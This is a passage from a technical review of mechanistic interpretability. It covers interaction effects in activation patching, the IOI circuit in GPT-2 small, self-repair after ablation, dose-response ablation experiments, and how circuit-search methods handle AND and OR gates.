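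This happens because the compiler stores each program variable in directions perpendicular to those of the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can be nonzero only if an operation that uses the patched component also uses something else that the corruption changes, as when it compares two counts. A search method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on these programs without being tested on the interactions found in a trained model. This is a reason not to treat a high score on such a benchmark as evidence about language models, though the benchmark still tests whether a method works when components don't interact.

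### The IOI circuit

The most detailed measurements concern the IOI task, because its circuit in GPT-2 small is one of the few that researchers have mapped by removing groups of heads as well as single ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the computation backwards from the output. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated one, and it preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

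Their proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assign these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. The table lists the range of mean effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in each group, in units of logit difference.

| Group | Heads | Function in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | PIE | INT | NIE |
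|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Mark the second "John" as a repetition | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction | 4 | Mark the same repetition using the previous token heads | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.06 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated subject, "John" | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
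| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output | 0.82 to 2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | −1.61 to −0.85 | 0.02 to 0.37 | −1.25 to −0.83 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Become more important when the name movers are gone | −0.36 to 0.48 | −0.37 to 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated. No single input produces such an average, so PIE and INT are not defined for their experiments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with one three-name sentence built from the same templates, and took every replacement value from that partner sentence.

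### What each ranking misses

L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) is a name mover and has the largest PIE of all 144 heads. Setting L9H9 to its clean output while the model runs on the three-name sentence raises the logit difference by 2.575. Setting it to its corrupted output while the model runs on the clean sentence lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. INT is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the head contributes about a ninth as much with a clean bypass as with a corrupted one. This is close to the OR case, in which the bypass supplies most of what the component adds. L9H9 ranks first by PIE but twelfth in the noising ranking.

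The name mover L9H6 is a more extreme case. Its PIE of 1.085 is the second largest, but its NIE of −0.473 ranks 142nd. Someone with only the noising result would conclude that L9H6 hurts the model on this task.

The heads earlier in the circuit show the reverse pattern. The S-inhibition head L8H6 ranks first by NIE (1.214) but 133rd by PIE (−0.021). The induction head L5H5 has an NIE of 1.082 and a PIE of 0.020. It marks a repeated name, but the corrupted sentence has three different names, so there is no repetition to mark. Restoring L5H5 alone in that sentence has almost no effect, because the heads that would use its output are still processing the corrupted sentence.

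The top 26 heads ranked by noising include 19 of the 26 heads in the circuit, and the top 26 ranked by denoising include 14. Denoising leaves out all the duplicate token and previous token heads and three of the four induction heads. Noising leaves out L9H6, both negative name movers and four backup heads. Four of these seven heads have large negative effects, so ranking by absolute size would include them, but three backup heads would still be missing.

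The two rankings nearly match when the inputs are made more similar by swapping the names. But noising then places all four induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with unrelated names. A sentence with swapped names still repeats a name, so the heads that respond to repetition should change little. The comparison shows less interaction partly because it tests less of the mechanism.

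For this reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not recommend subtracting INT. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that a quantity often considered a statistical nuisance can carry clinical information. In GPT-2 small, the sign and size of INT match the groups in the table fairly well. But years of earlier work on this circuit had already identified those groups. Inferring a component's role from INT is much harder in a model where nobody has found components with such distinct roles.

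PIE also varies a good deal across sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are precise, but they are a poor guide to what a given head does on a given sentence.

### Several components at once

Circuit studies usually replace many components together. Let $Y(\mathcal{C})$ be the output when the model runs on the clean input and every component in the set $\mathcal{C}$ takes its corrupted value, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the ordinary clean run. For two components,

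$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B\}) = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B)$$

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$$

The cross-interaction, xINT, is the part of the joint loss that the separate losses do not account for. It also equals the change in the NIE of either component once the experimenter has replaced the other. For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

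$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{M \in \mathcal{C}} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{C} \\ |\mathcal{T}| \ge 2}} \mathrm{xINT}(\mathcal{T})$$

The xINT of a larger set $\mathcal{T}$ follows the pattern of the formula for pairs. It is a signed sum of the outputs after replacing each subset of $\mathcal{T}$, including the empty one. An output is subtracted if the subset leaves out an even number of components and added if it leaves out an odd number. Each NIE can in turn be written as PIE plus INT. The second sum has a term for every subset of two or more components, which makes 67,108,837 terms for a circuit of 26 heads.

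In the toy cases, xINT has the opposite sign to INT. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are the only inputs to an AND and both are 1. Replacing either with a 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does replacing both. The separate drops add up to 2, which is 1 more than the joint drop, so xINT is −1, while INT was +1. For OR, replacing either input alone leaves the output unchanged and replacing both lowers it by 1, so xINT is +1, while INT was −1.

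The signs differ because INT measures the effect of restoring the two parts, while the cross-interaction measures the effect of removing them. INT is the gain from restoring both parts in the corrupted run, minus the sum of the gains from restoring each alone. The cross-interaction is the same difference, computed for the losses from removing the parts from the clean run. In an AND, both parts are necessary, so the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, but removing the second part after the first causes no further loss.

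This reversal holds only when $B$ is the whole bypass of $A$. In a real network, $B$ is one head among many, and the INT of $A$ does not determine its cross-interaction with $B$. For example, in the network from the previous section with the extra term $c\,(h_1 - x_1)(h_2 - x_2)$, a clean input of (1, 1) and a corrupted input of (0, 0) give each hidden neuron an INT of zero, but the cross-interaction of the two neurons is $-c$.

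Single and joint measurements also differ in the IOI circuit. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced pairs of heads, every S-inhibition head had a negative cross-interaction with every induction head and a positive one with both negative name movers. The largest negative value was −0.503, between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5, and the largest positive value was +0.630, between L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7. L8H6 uses information from L5H5, so corrupting one reduces the other's effect. L10H7 does less harm once L8H6 stops working, and its NIE shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62.

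Replacing whole groups gives the most striking numbers.

| Heads replaced with corrupted values | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head causes a smaller loss than replacing the circuit alone, both on average and for 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. The losses from replacing the circuit and the remaining heads separately add up to 6.19, so their cross-interaction is −2.52, allowing for rounding. If we take 3.56 as the intact model's score, the model scores the two names almost equally when all heads are replaced, while replacing only the circuit makes it score the wrong name higher by more than 1.

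The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted. The usual test of circuit faithfulness replaces these heads while the circuit runs normally, so it measures only the first effect. An abstraction that discards the outside heads treats them as ignorable, even though their contribution in this experiment changes sign with the state of the circuit.

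Other measurements suggest that interactions are not limited to the IOI heads, although each measurement is narrow in scope. In the Greater-Than circuit of GPT-2 small, replacing MLP layers 1 and 2 with their average outputs degrades performance by 0.374 and 0.517 separately, but by 1.107 together. On the IOI task, Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could not do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

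The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) separates five heads that repeat earlier patterns from the rest of each group of communicating heads. In four models, the separate effects of these two parts add up to well over the effect of the whole group. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) set one head and one MLP layer to zero in a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The joint effect differed noticeably from the sum of the separate effects, but the paper tested only three such pairs.

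*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the name mover heads and their backups together from GPT-2 small lowers performance by almost twice the sum of their individual effects, while the effects of removing a random set of heads of the same size are roughly additive. Scores for individual heads may therefore predict joint effects quite well for most sets, but not for the sets that a circuit study is most likely to examine.

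### What one signed number hides

INT and xINT are signed, so their values can cancel when averaged. Suppose a network computes the exclusive or (XOR) of a component $m$ and its bypass $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the clean input sets $(m, b)$ to (1, 0) and the corrupted input sets it to (0, 1), both ordinary runs return 1 and both patched runs return 0, so INT is +2. If the clean input gives (1, 1) and the corrupted input gives (0, 0), INT is −2. The mean over these two pairs is zero, although the component's effect depends entirely on the bypass. A mean INT near zero is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the individual values are also small.

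*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) proves a related result for a model with three inputs. The model outputs 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1, so any two of the bits give no information about the output. Standard interaction scores for pairs of inputs either return zero, because averaging over the third bit removes the effect, or spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4. Neither result shows that all three inputs are needed at once. The theorem covers only this model and scores for pairs, and a separate three-way term, like those in the decomposition above, would register the effect.

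Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with three. They define the gain from a component as the improvement in the output when we keep that component intact, given a particular set of other components that are also intact. Let $U$ be the smallest gain over all such sets, $\pi$ the gain when all the other chosen components are ablated, and $L^{\max}$ the largest gain. Then

$$R = \pi - U, \qquad S = L^{\max} - \pi, \qquad U + R + S = L^{\max}$$

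$U$ is the unique part, which the component contributes even in the least favourable setting. $R$ is the redundant part, which it can lose when other components are present, and $S$ is the synergistic part, which it can gain from them. For the three bits, each input has a gain of 0 alone and 1/2 when the other two are known, so the profile is (0, 0, 1/2).

They then applied this to ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, running the model with all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated heads. The S-inhibition head L8H6 improves the logit difference by 0.467 when the other nine are ablated, and by between 0.320 and 1.815 across all combinations. Its profile is $U$ = 0.320, $R$ = 0.147 and $S$ = 1.348, so most of its potential contribution depends on other heads. The gain from the name mover L9H9 ranges from −0.271 to 0.534 depending on which other heads are intact, and a single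 average would hide this variation.

These figures are not comparable with PIE, although Aghilar and colleagues describe $\pi$ as an activation patching score. For L9H9, $\pi$ is −0.052 while PIE is 2.575. Denoising replaces L9H9's output with a stored clean-run output that already contains the right name. In the ten-head experiment, L9H9 has to compute its output while the S-inhibition heads are ablated, so it probably lacks the information needed to select the right name. The 134 heads outside the chosen ten also remain intact.

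The profile also depends on which heads the analysis includes. When Aghilar and colleagues extended it to 26 heads, the synergistic part of L9H9 rose from 0.586 to 2.560. They score a pair's synergy as its largest positive departure from additivity over all combinations, and its redundancy as its largest negative departure. In the ten-head data, synergy is larger than redundancy for both name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039), although they describe pairs within a group as mostly redundant. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly larger in both groups.

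The two papers agree on other pairs, despite their different methods. Induction and S-inhibition heads have an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003 in the ten-head data, which matches their negative cross-interactions. Negative name movers and S-inhibition heads are strongly redundant in the 26-head data, which matches their positive cross-interactions. But "redundant" is misleading for the second pair, because S-inhibition heads help the model find the right name and negative name movers work against it, mostly when the S-inhibition heads are active. Two heads that both copied "Mary" to the output, and could each replace the other, could get the same label.

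## Do other components compensate when one is replaced?

Other components often compensate, though usually only partly and by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. When an experimenter replaces one component, later components change what they add to the output, and performance drops less than expected from the replaced component's own contribution. Researchers call this self-repair. It matters for faithfulness because the intervention used to test an explanation also changes parts of the network that the explanation may treat as fixed.

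Suppose component P adds 10 to the logit of the correct token, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 7, so the logit is 3. An explanation that has one variable for each component, and computes both directly from the input, gives the right output on every ordinary run. If we set P to 0, this explanation predicts a logit of −7, but the network returns 0 because N then subtracts nothing. The explanation omits N's dependence on P, which the rule N = −0.7P captures.

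A model that leaves N out can also pass the test if its rule for the output is 0.3P, because that rule already includes N's compensation. But this works only if N's response depends on P alone, so whether such a model passes depends on how regular self-repair is.

### Early measurements

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. They measured every layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top token while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

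"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that replacing a layer's output had a smaller total effect than direct effect for most prompts and layers. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, since a replacement can also deprive later layers of information they need. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer added more to the top token's logit than before, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the replaced layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and nearly all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

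Wang and colleagues suggested that backup behaviour in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model also showed backup behaviour and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They used small and medium open models, including the Pythia and GPT-2 families and Llama-7B. Their measure is

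$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the replacement, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly, and replacing it removes this contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, on average, on the tokens where their direct effect was largest, but the amount varied widely. For the same head, the repair was sometimes negligible and sometimes larger than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the loss from replacing the head. These results count against a rule like 0.3P, which requires the same proportion of repair on every prompt.

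### Normalisation and erasure

Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. One is the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. If a head is in the last layer and nothing computes anything from its output before this step, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

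where $S'$ is the size after the replacement. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and every remaining contribution grows. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, although no other component has changed its output.

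For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when the replacement came from other text, and on all of them when the replacement was zero. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%.

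The other cause is erasure, as in the example of P and N. A few neurons in a late MLP layer lower the logit that an earlier head raises, and they lower it less once the head is gone. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear mechanism or simple rule was unlikely.

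Compensation is less of a concern in searches for circuits, which only have to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partly underestimating their importance rarely moves one of them below the cutoff. Such errors matter more for a causal abstraction, because its rules have to predict the output after the replacement.

### Scoring heads again after a removal

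*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that, in the intact model, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed alone. Its remedy is to measure each candidate twice. For a candidate $u$ and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of primary components,

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } \mathcal{S} \text{ already removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } \mathcal{S} \text{ intact})$$

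Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared change in the model's logits across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gives each token. A positive score means $u$ matters more once $\mathcal{S}$ is gone. Each candidate needs only two runs. The difference between the two underlying logit changes includes interactions of every order between $u$ and $\mathcal{S}$.

The main test used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The primary set was the three name mover heads, and the method had to find, among the remaining 141 heads, the eight that Wang and colleagues had labelled backup name movers. The results are given as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so chance is 0.5.

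| Ranking of the 141 heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score computed on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Difference between the two effects | 0.941 |
| Same difference, with other heads in place of the name movers | 0.40 |
| Same difference, with normalisation held fixed | 0.983 |

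The row with other heads averages 16 sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them does about as much damage as removing the name movers at similar depths. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is damaged. Given the last row, normalisation is unlikely to explain the ranking.

A high AUC shows only that the scores agree with the labels, which Wang and colleagues had also assigned by removing the name movers. A more independent test removes the name movers and prevents compensation by fixing eight other heads at the outputs they have in the intact model. Removing the name movers alone lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Fixing the eight documented backup heads lowered it by a further 0.57. Fixing the eight highest-scoring heads instead lowered it by a further 0.90, so some of the compensation seems to come from heads outside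 the documented list. Fixing eight random heads lowered it by a further 0.27, with a wide margin of error.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve further tests on four groups of heads, the score's rank correlation with measured repair was positive eleven times but averaged only 0.12. Someone must also supply the primary set, so the method can only complete a mechanism that is already partly known.

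### Why one removal cannot settle how compensation works

Removing a component once shows how much a later component's contribution changed, but gives little evidence about the rule behind the change. McGrath and colleagues describe two rules, erasure and a switch that turns on when the earlier component departs from its normal value. The table adds a third, in which the later component compensates in proportion to the shortfall. The earlier component's normal value in the table is 1.

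| Rule | Contribution at 1 | Contribution at 0.5 | Contribution at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional replacement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing the earlier component changes the later component's contribution by +1 in all three cases. Distinguishing erasure from the other two requires knowing the contribution before removal, and distinguishing the switch from proportional replacement requires testing an intermediate setting of the earlier component. A high-level model needs a different rule for each case.

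In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran the experiment with intermediate settings. They claim that self-repair in their tests occurs mainly because later components already counteract the earlier one in the intact model, and removing the earlier one releases that opposition. They tested four open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged statements true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The paper measures output by the margin, which is the average logit of the right kind of answer minus that of the wrong kind.

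In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the margin. Let $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ be a core neuron's activations on a statement and its partner, $m$ their midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Fixing the neuron at any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it is the same for both statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value.

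Standard ablations give uneven doses on this scale. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap. For the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. If the activations were 3 and 2.8, zero would be a dose of −29 for the true statement. Some of the variation in earlier measurements of self-repair may therefore come from the replacement values, but those studies didn't use this scale, and nobody can calculate their doses from their results.

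### The nested intervention and the dose law

To measure what a later direction contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. Run the statement with the core fixed at dose $\lambda$ and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with the core fixed at the same distance on the other side of the midpoint, and store the later direction's activation.
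3. Run the original statement again with the core at dose $\lambda$ and the later direction fixed at the stored activation.
4. Subtract the new margin from the one in the first step.

The result, $E_r(\lambda)$, is positive if direction $r$ supports the right answer at that dose and negative if it works against it. Both margins come from runs with the same dose, so the core's own effect on the margin cancels. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose

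$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The gain $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the contribution depends on the core. The term $\text{own}_r$ is what remains at dose 0, when the core has the same value for both statements, so $r$ can differ between them only through other routes. The fit uses a separate $\text{own}_r$ for true and false statements but a single gain.

A linear network would follow this law exactly, because the part of $r$'s activation that comes from the core would change in proportion to the dose. Compensation therefore needs no special repair mechanism and no nonlinearity, but it can still produce a cross-interaction. In the example with N = −0.7P, setting P to 0 lowers the output by 3, setting N to 0 raises it by 7, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 3. The separate losses sum to −4 and the joint loss is 3, so the cross-interaction is +7.

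Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the core. The gain was reliably negative for 52, reliably positive for 16, and too uncertain to classify for the other 13, so most of these directions shift towards the right answer as the core's signal weakens. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The out-of-sample R² was 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral. To check the law on another task, they tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention followed it, all with negative gains.

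The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so they test whether the response is smooth more than whether it is linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the held-out doses much better, although the extra curvature hardly changed the gains. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the law no longer holds for most directions. The figures from the four larger models also come from one task and one answer position.

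Ahmad and colleagues considered only directions whose output weights most strongly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They note that the ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to this selection. The selection would miss neurons that compensate without promoting or suppressing such words.

Normalisation could account for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution in the three models and three neurons checked. This doesn't contradict the figure of around 30% from earlier work, because moving the core towards its partner's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as a deletion does.

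### Released opposition or recruited backup

It is hard to dispute that the compensating relation exists before the removal, because the weights are fixed and already determine how the model responds to any intervention. This would be true even if the later component simply switched on when the earlier one was removed. The empirical claims are that the response is gradual and that the later component works against the right answer in the intact model.

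The first is well supported on the true/false task. A sharp switch would leave the contribution near one of its extremes at the half doses, but the fitted lines were off by a median of only 9% of each direction's range. The table, which bears on the second, gives the contributions implied by the fitted lines, averaged over true and false statements, for the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature and for one direction in an attention head.

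| Model and direction | Core intact (+1) | Core neutral (0) | Core swapped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neuron L23.n8972 | −0.047 | −0.015 | 0.017 |
| Gemma, neuron L38.n7088 | −0.945 | −0.218 | 0.510 |
| Qwen, neuron L27.n13033 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Mistral, neuron L31.n8773 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.006 |
| Mistral, attention direction L22.h20.svd0 | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.385 |

The four neurons fit the idea of released opposition well. They lower the margin in the intact model and lower it less when the core's signal is gone. Where they support the right answer, they do so because the core now carries the wrong signal and they oppose it.

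The attention direction also has a negative gain and is one of the 52, but it already supports the right answer in the intact model and supports it more as the core weakens. This makes it more like a backup that is already partly active. Several others among the 52 also contribute positively in the intact model, though mostly by small amounts. "Opposing" therefore describes how these directions respond to the core, not necessarily how they affect the answer.

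The rival view, that a removal brings dormant backups into use, does not fully fit the evidence either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup heads of the IOI circuit as dormant, yet reports that their combined direct contribution to the logit difference is 0.57 before the removal and 1.68 after it. This contribution also rises step by step as the experimenters remove more of the name movers. Because the heads already add to the logit difference before the removal, the increase is neither the loss of an opposing effect nor the activation of heads that previously contributed nothing.

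Rushing and Nanda suggest how such a rise could happen. Several heads may be able to copy the missing name, and the first to do so may also remove the signal that the task is unfinished. If an experimenter replaced that head, the signal would remain and a later head would respond to it. In support of this, the backup heads began to copy names when they were fed the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda call the wider hypothesis speculative, and observe that the heads that detect repeated text don't seem to show self-repair. A gradual response of this kind could also fit the dose law, so a good fit isn't enough to tell released opposition from backup.

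### What "backup" means for the eight heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effect of each documented backup head changes when the name movers are replaced, using the same 1,000 sentence pairs as for their other IOI measurements. The table gives each head's NIE (the effect on the logit difference of replacing that head) with the name movers intact and with all three already replaced. The change in NIE is the head's cross-interaction with the name movers as a group.

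| Head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Name movers intact | Name movers replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers its score | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
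| L11H9 | Attends to both names equally and copies both | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Attends to both names equally and copies both | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | Attends to the first mention of the repeated name and raises its score | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that behave most like name movers have nearly the same average effect whether or not the name movers are working. The two heads on the backup list that change most behave differently. L10H2 becomes about six times as important, and L11H2 goes from hurting the task to helping it. L10H7, a negative name mover that isn't on the backup list, changes even more, with its effect going from −1.25 to +0.27. The two heads that compensate most in this experiment, L10H7 and L11H2, therefore worked against the right answer beforehand, as Ahmad and colleagues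 would predict. L10H2 looks more like a conventional backup.

When the name movers are replaced, L9H0 and L9H7 cannot compensate by changing their output. Two of the name movers are in the same layer as these heads, and the third is in the layer above. Heads in the same layer all read the residual stream before any of them adds to it. Replacing the name movers can therefore change only how the output of L9H0 and L9H7 affects later layers.

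These heads could receive the label because Wang and colleagues gave it to heads outside the other groups whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed. A head whose effect was just as large before the removal also meets that criterion. The AUC of 0.94 for finding the eight heads is compatible with this, because the score in that experiment responds to changes in the logits of all tokens, while the table concerns only the two names, and because a head can rank above most of the other 133 without its effect on the task growing much.

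Like the PIE values, these averages don't show the variation between sentence pairs. The confidence interval for the change in L10H10 implies a standard deviation of about 0.26, more than twice the head's average effect with the name movers intact.

A component can also compensate for one part of a network and depend on another. In the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that MLP layer 2 matters more when layer 1 or layer 3 is missing, but less when layer 0 is missing. Whether a component is a "backup" therefore depends on what the experimenter removed and which output is measured. An abstraction that groups all eight heads with the name movers because they are labeled backups would assume a relation that at least three of them don't show on average. If a high-level model gives L10H2 and L11H2 their own variables, its rules for those variables need to take the state of the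 name movers into account.

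## Which interventions can reveal an interaction that the explanation leaves out?

An intervention can reveal a missing interaction only if it gives the interacting parts a combination of values for which the network and the high-level model have different outputs. Tests differ in which combinations they produce, and the table compares them on three of the networks constructed earlier. The first two networks each have two neurons that copy a binary input. The output is the OR of the neurons in one network and their AND in the other, but the explanation includes only one of the neurons. In the third network, the explanation includes both neurons but omits the term $c\,(h_1 - x_1)(h_2 - x_2)$, which is nonzero only when both neurons differ from their inputs. Clean inputs are 1 and corrupted inputs are 0.

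| Test | OR, one neuron omitted | AND, one neuron omitted | Extra term omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one neuron | Revealed | Missed | Missed |
| Denoising one neuron | Missed | Revealed | Missed |
| Single interchange, all pairs of inputs | Revealed | Revealed | Missed |
| Path patching, one connection at a time, both directions | Revealed | Revealed | Missed |
| Single and joint interchange, separate sources | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
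| Causal scrubbing, outputs compared input by input | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Causal scrubbing, average outputs compared | Revealed | Revealed | Missed |

Path patching replaces a component's value only along chosen connections, and causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

The first two rows assume that we compare the network with a prediction. If we noise one neuron of the OR network, the output stays at 1 while the high-level model predicts 0, so the test fails and we learn that the explanation is missing something. Someone searching for a circuit has no such prediction, so they see from the same run that the neuron has no effect and drop it, which can leave their explanation incomplete.

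### AND, OR and additive gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues analyse the search problem using three kinds of gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). A gate is a receiving component together with the components that send it information. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all the senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver sums the senders' contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda had already reached some of the same conclusions in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Chen and colleagues cite that paper for the point that denoising quickly recovers OR gates.

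| | AND gate | OR gate | Additive gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising finds | Every connection | One connection or none | Every connection |
| Denoising finds | One connection or none | Every connection | Every connection |

Noising finds either one connection of an OR gate or none, depending on the search method. Suppose the senders are $A_1$ and $A_2$. A greedy search that starts with $A_1$ corrupts it, finds no change and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting $A_2$ then switches the receiver off, so the search keeps $A_2$. If it starts with $A_2$, it keeps $A_1$ instead. A method that learns a mask over all connections at once also keeps one, because removing both would change the output, and drops the other to keep the circuit small. Which one it keeps depends on the mask's initial values. A method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact finds neither.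 The same happens for AND gates under denoising.

Chen and colleagues checked this on a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, each of which contributes a fixed value of 1 unless removed. Let $x$ be the sum of the two contributions, and let $\mathrm{ReLU}$ turn negative numbers into 0. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ acts as an AND gate, and $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ acts as an OR gate. For the additive gate, they raised the second contribution to 1.5 and used $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. They tested one method of each kind, namely ACDC (greedy), EdgePruning (masks) and EAP (gradients). All three behaved as expected in both directions.

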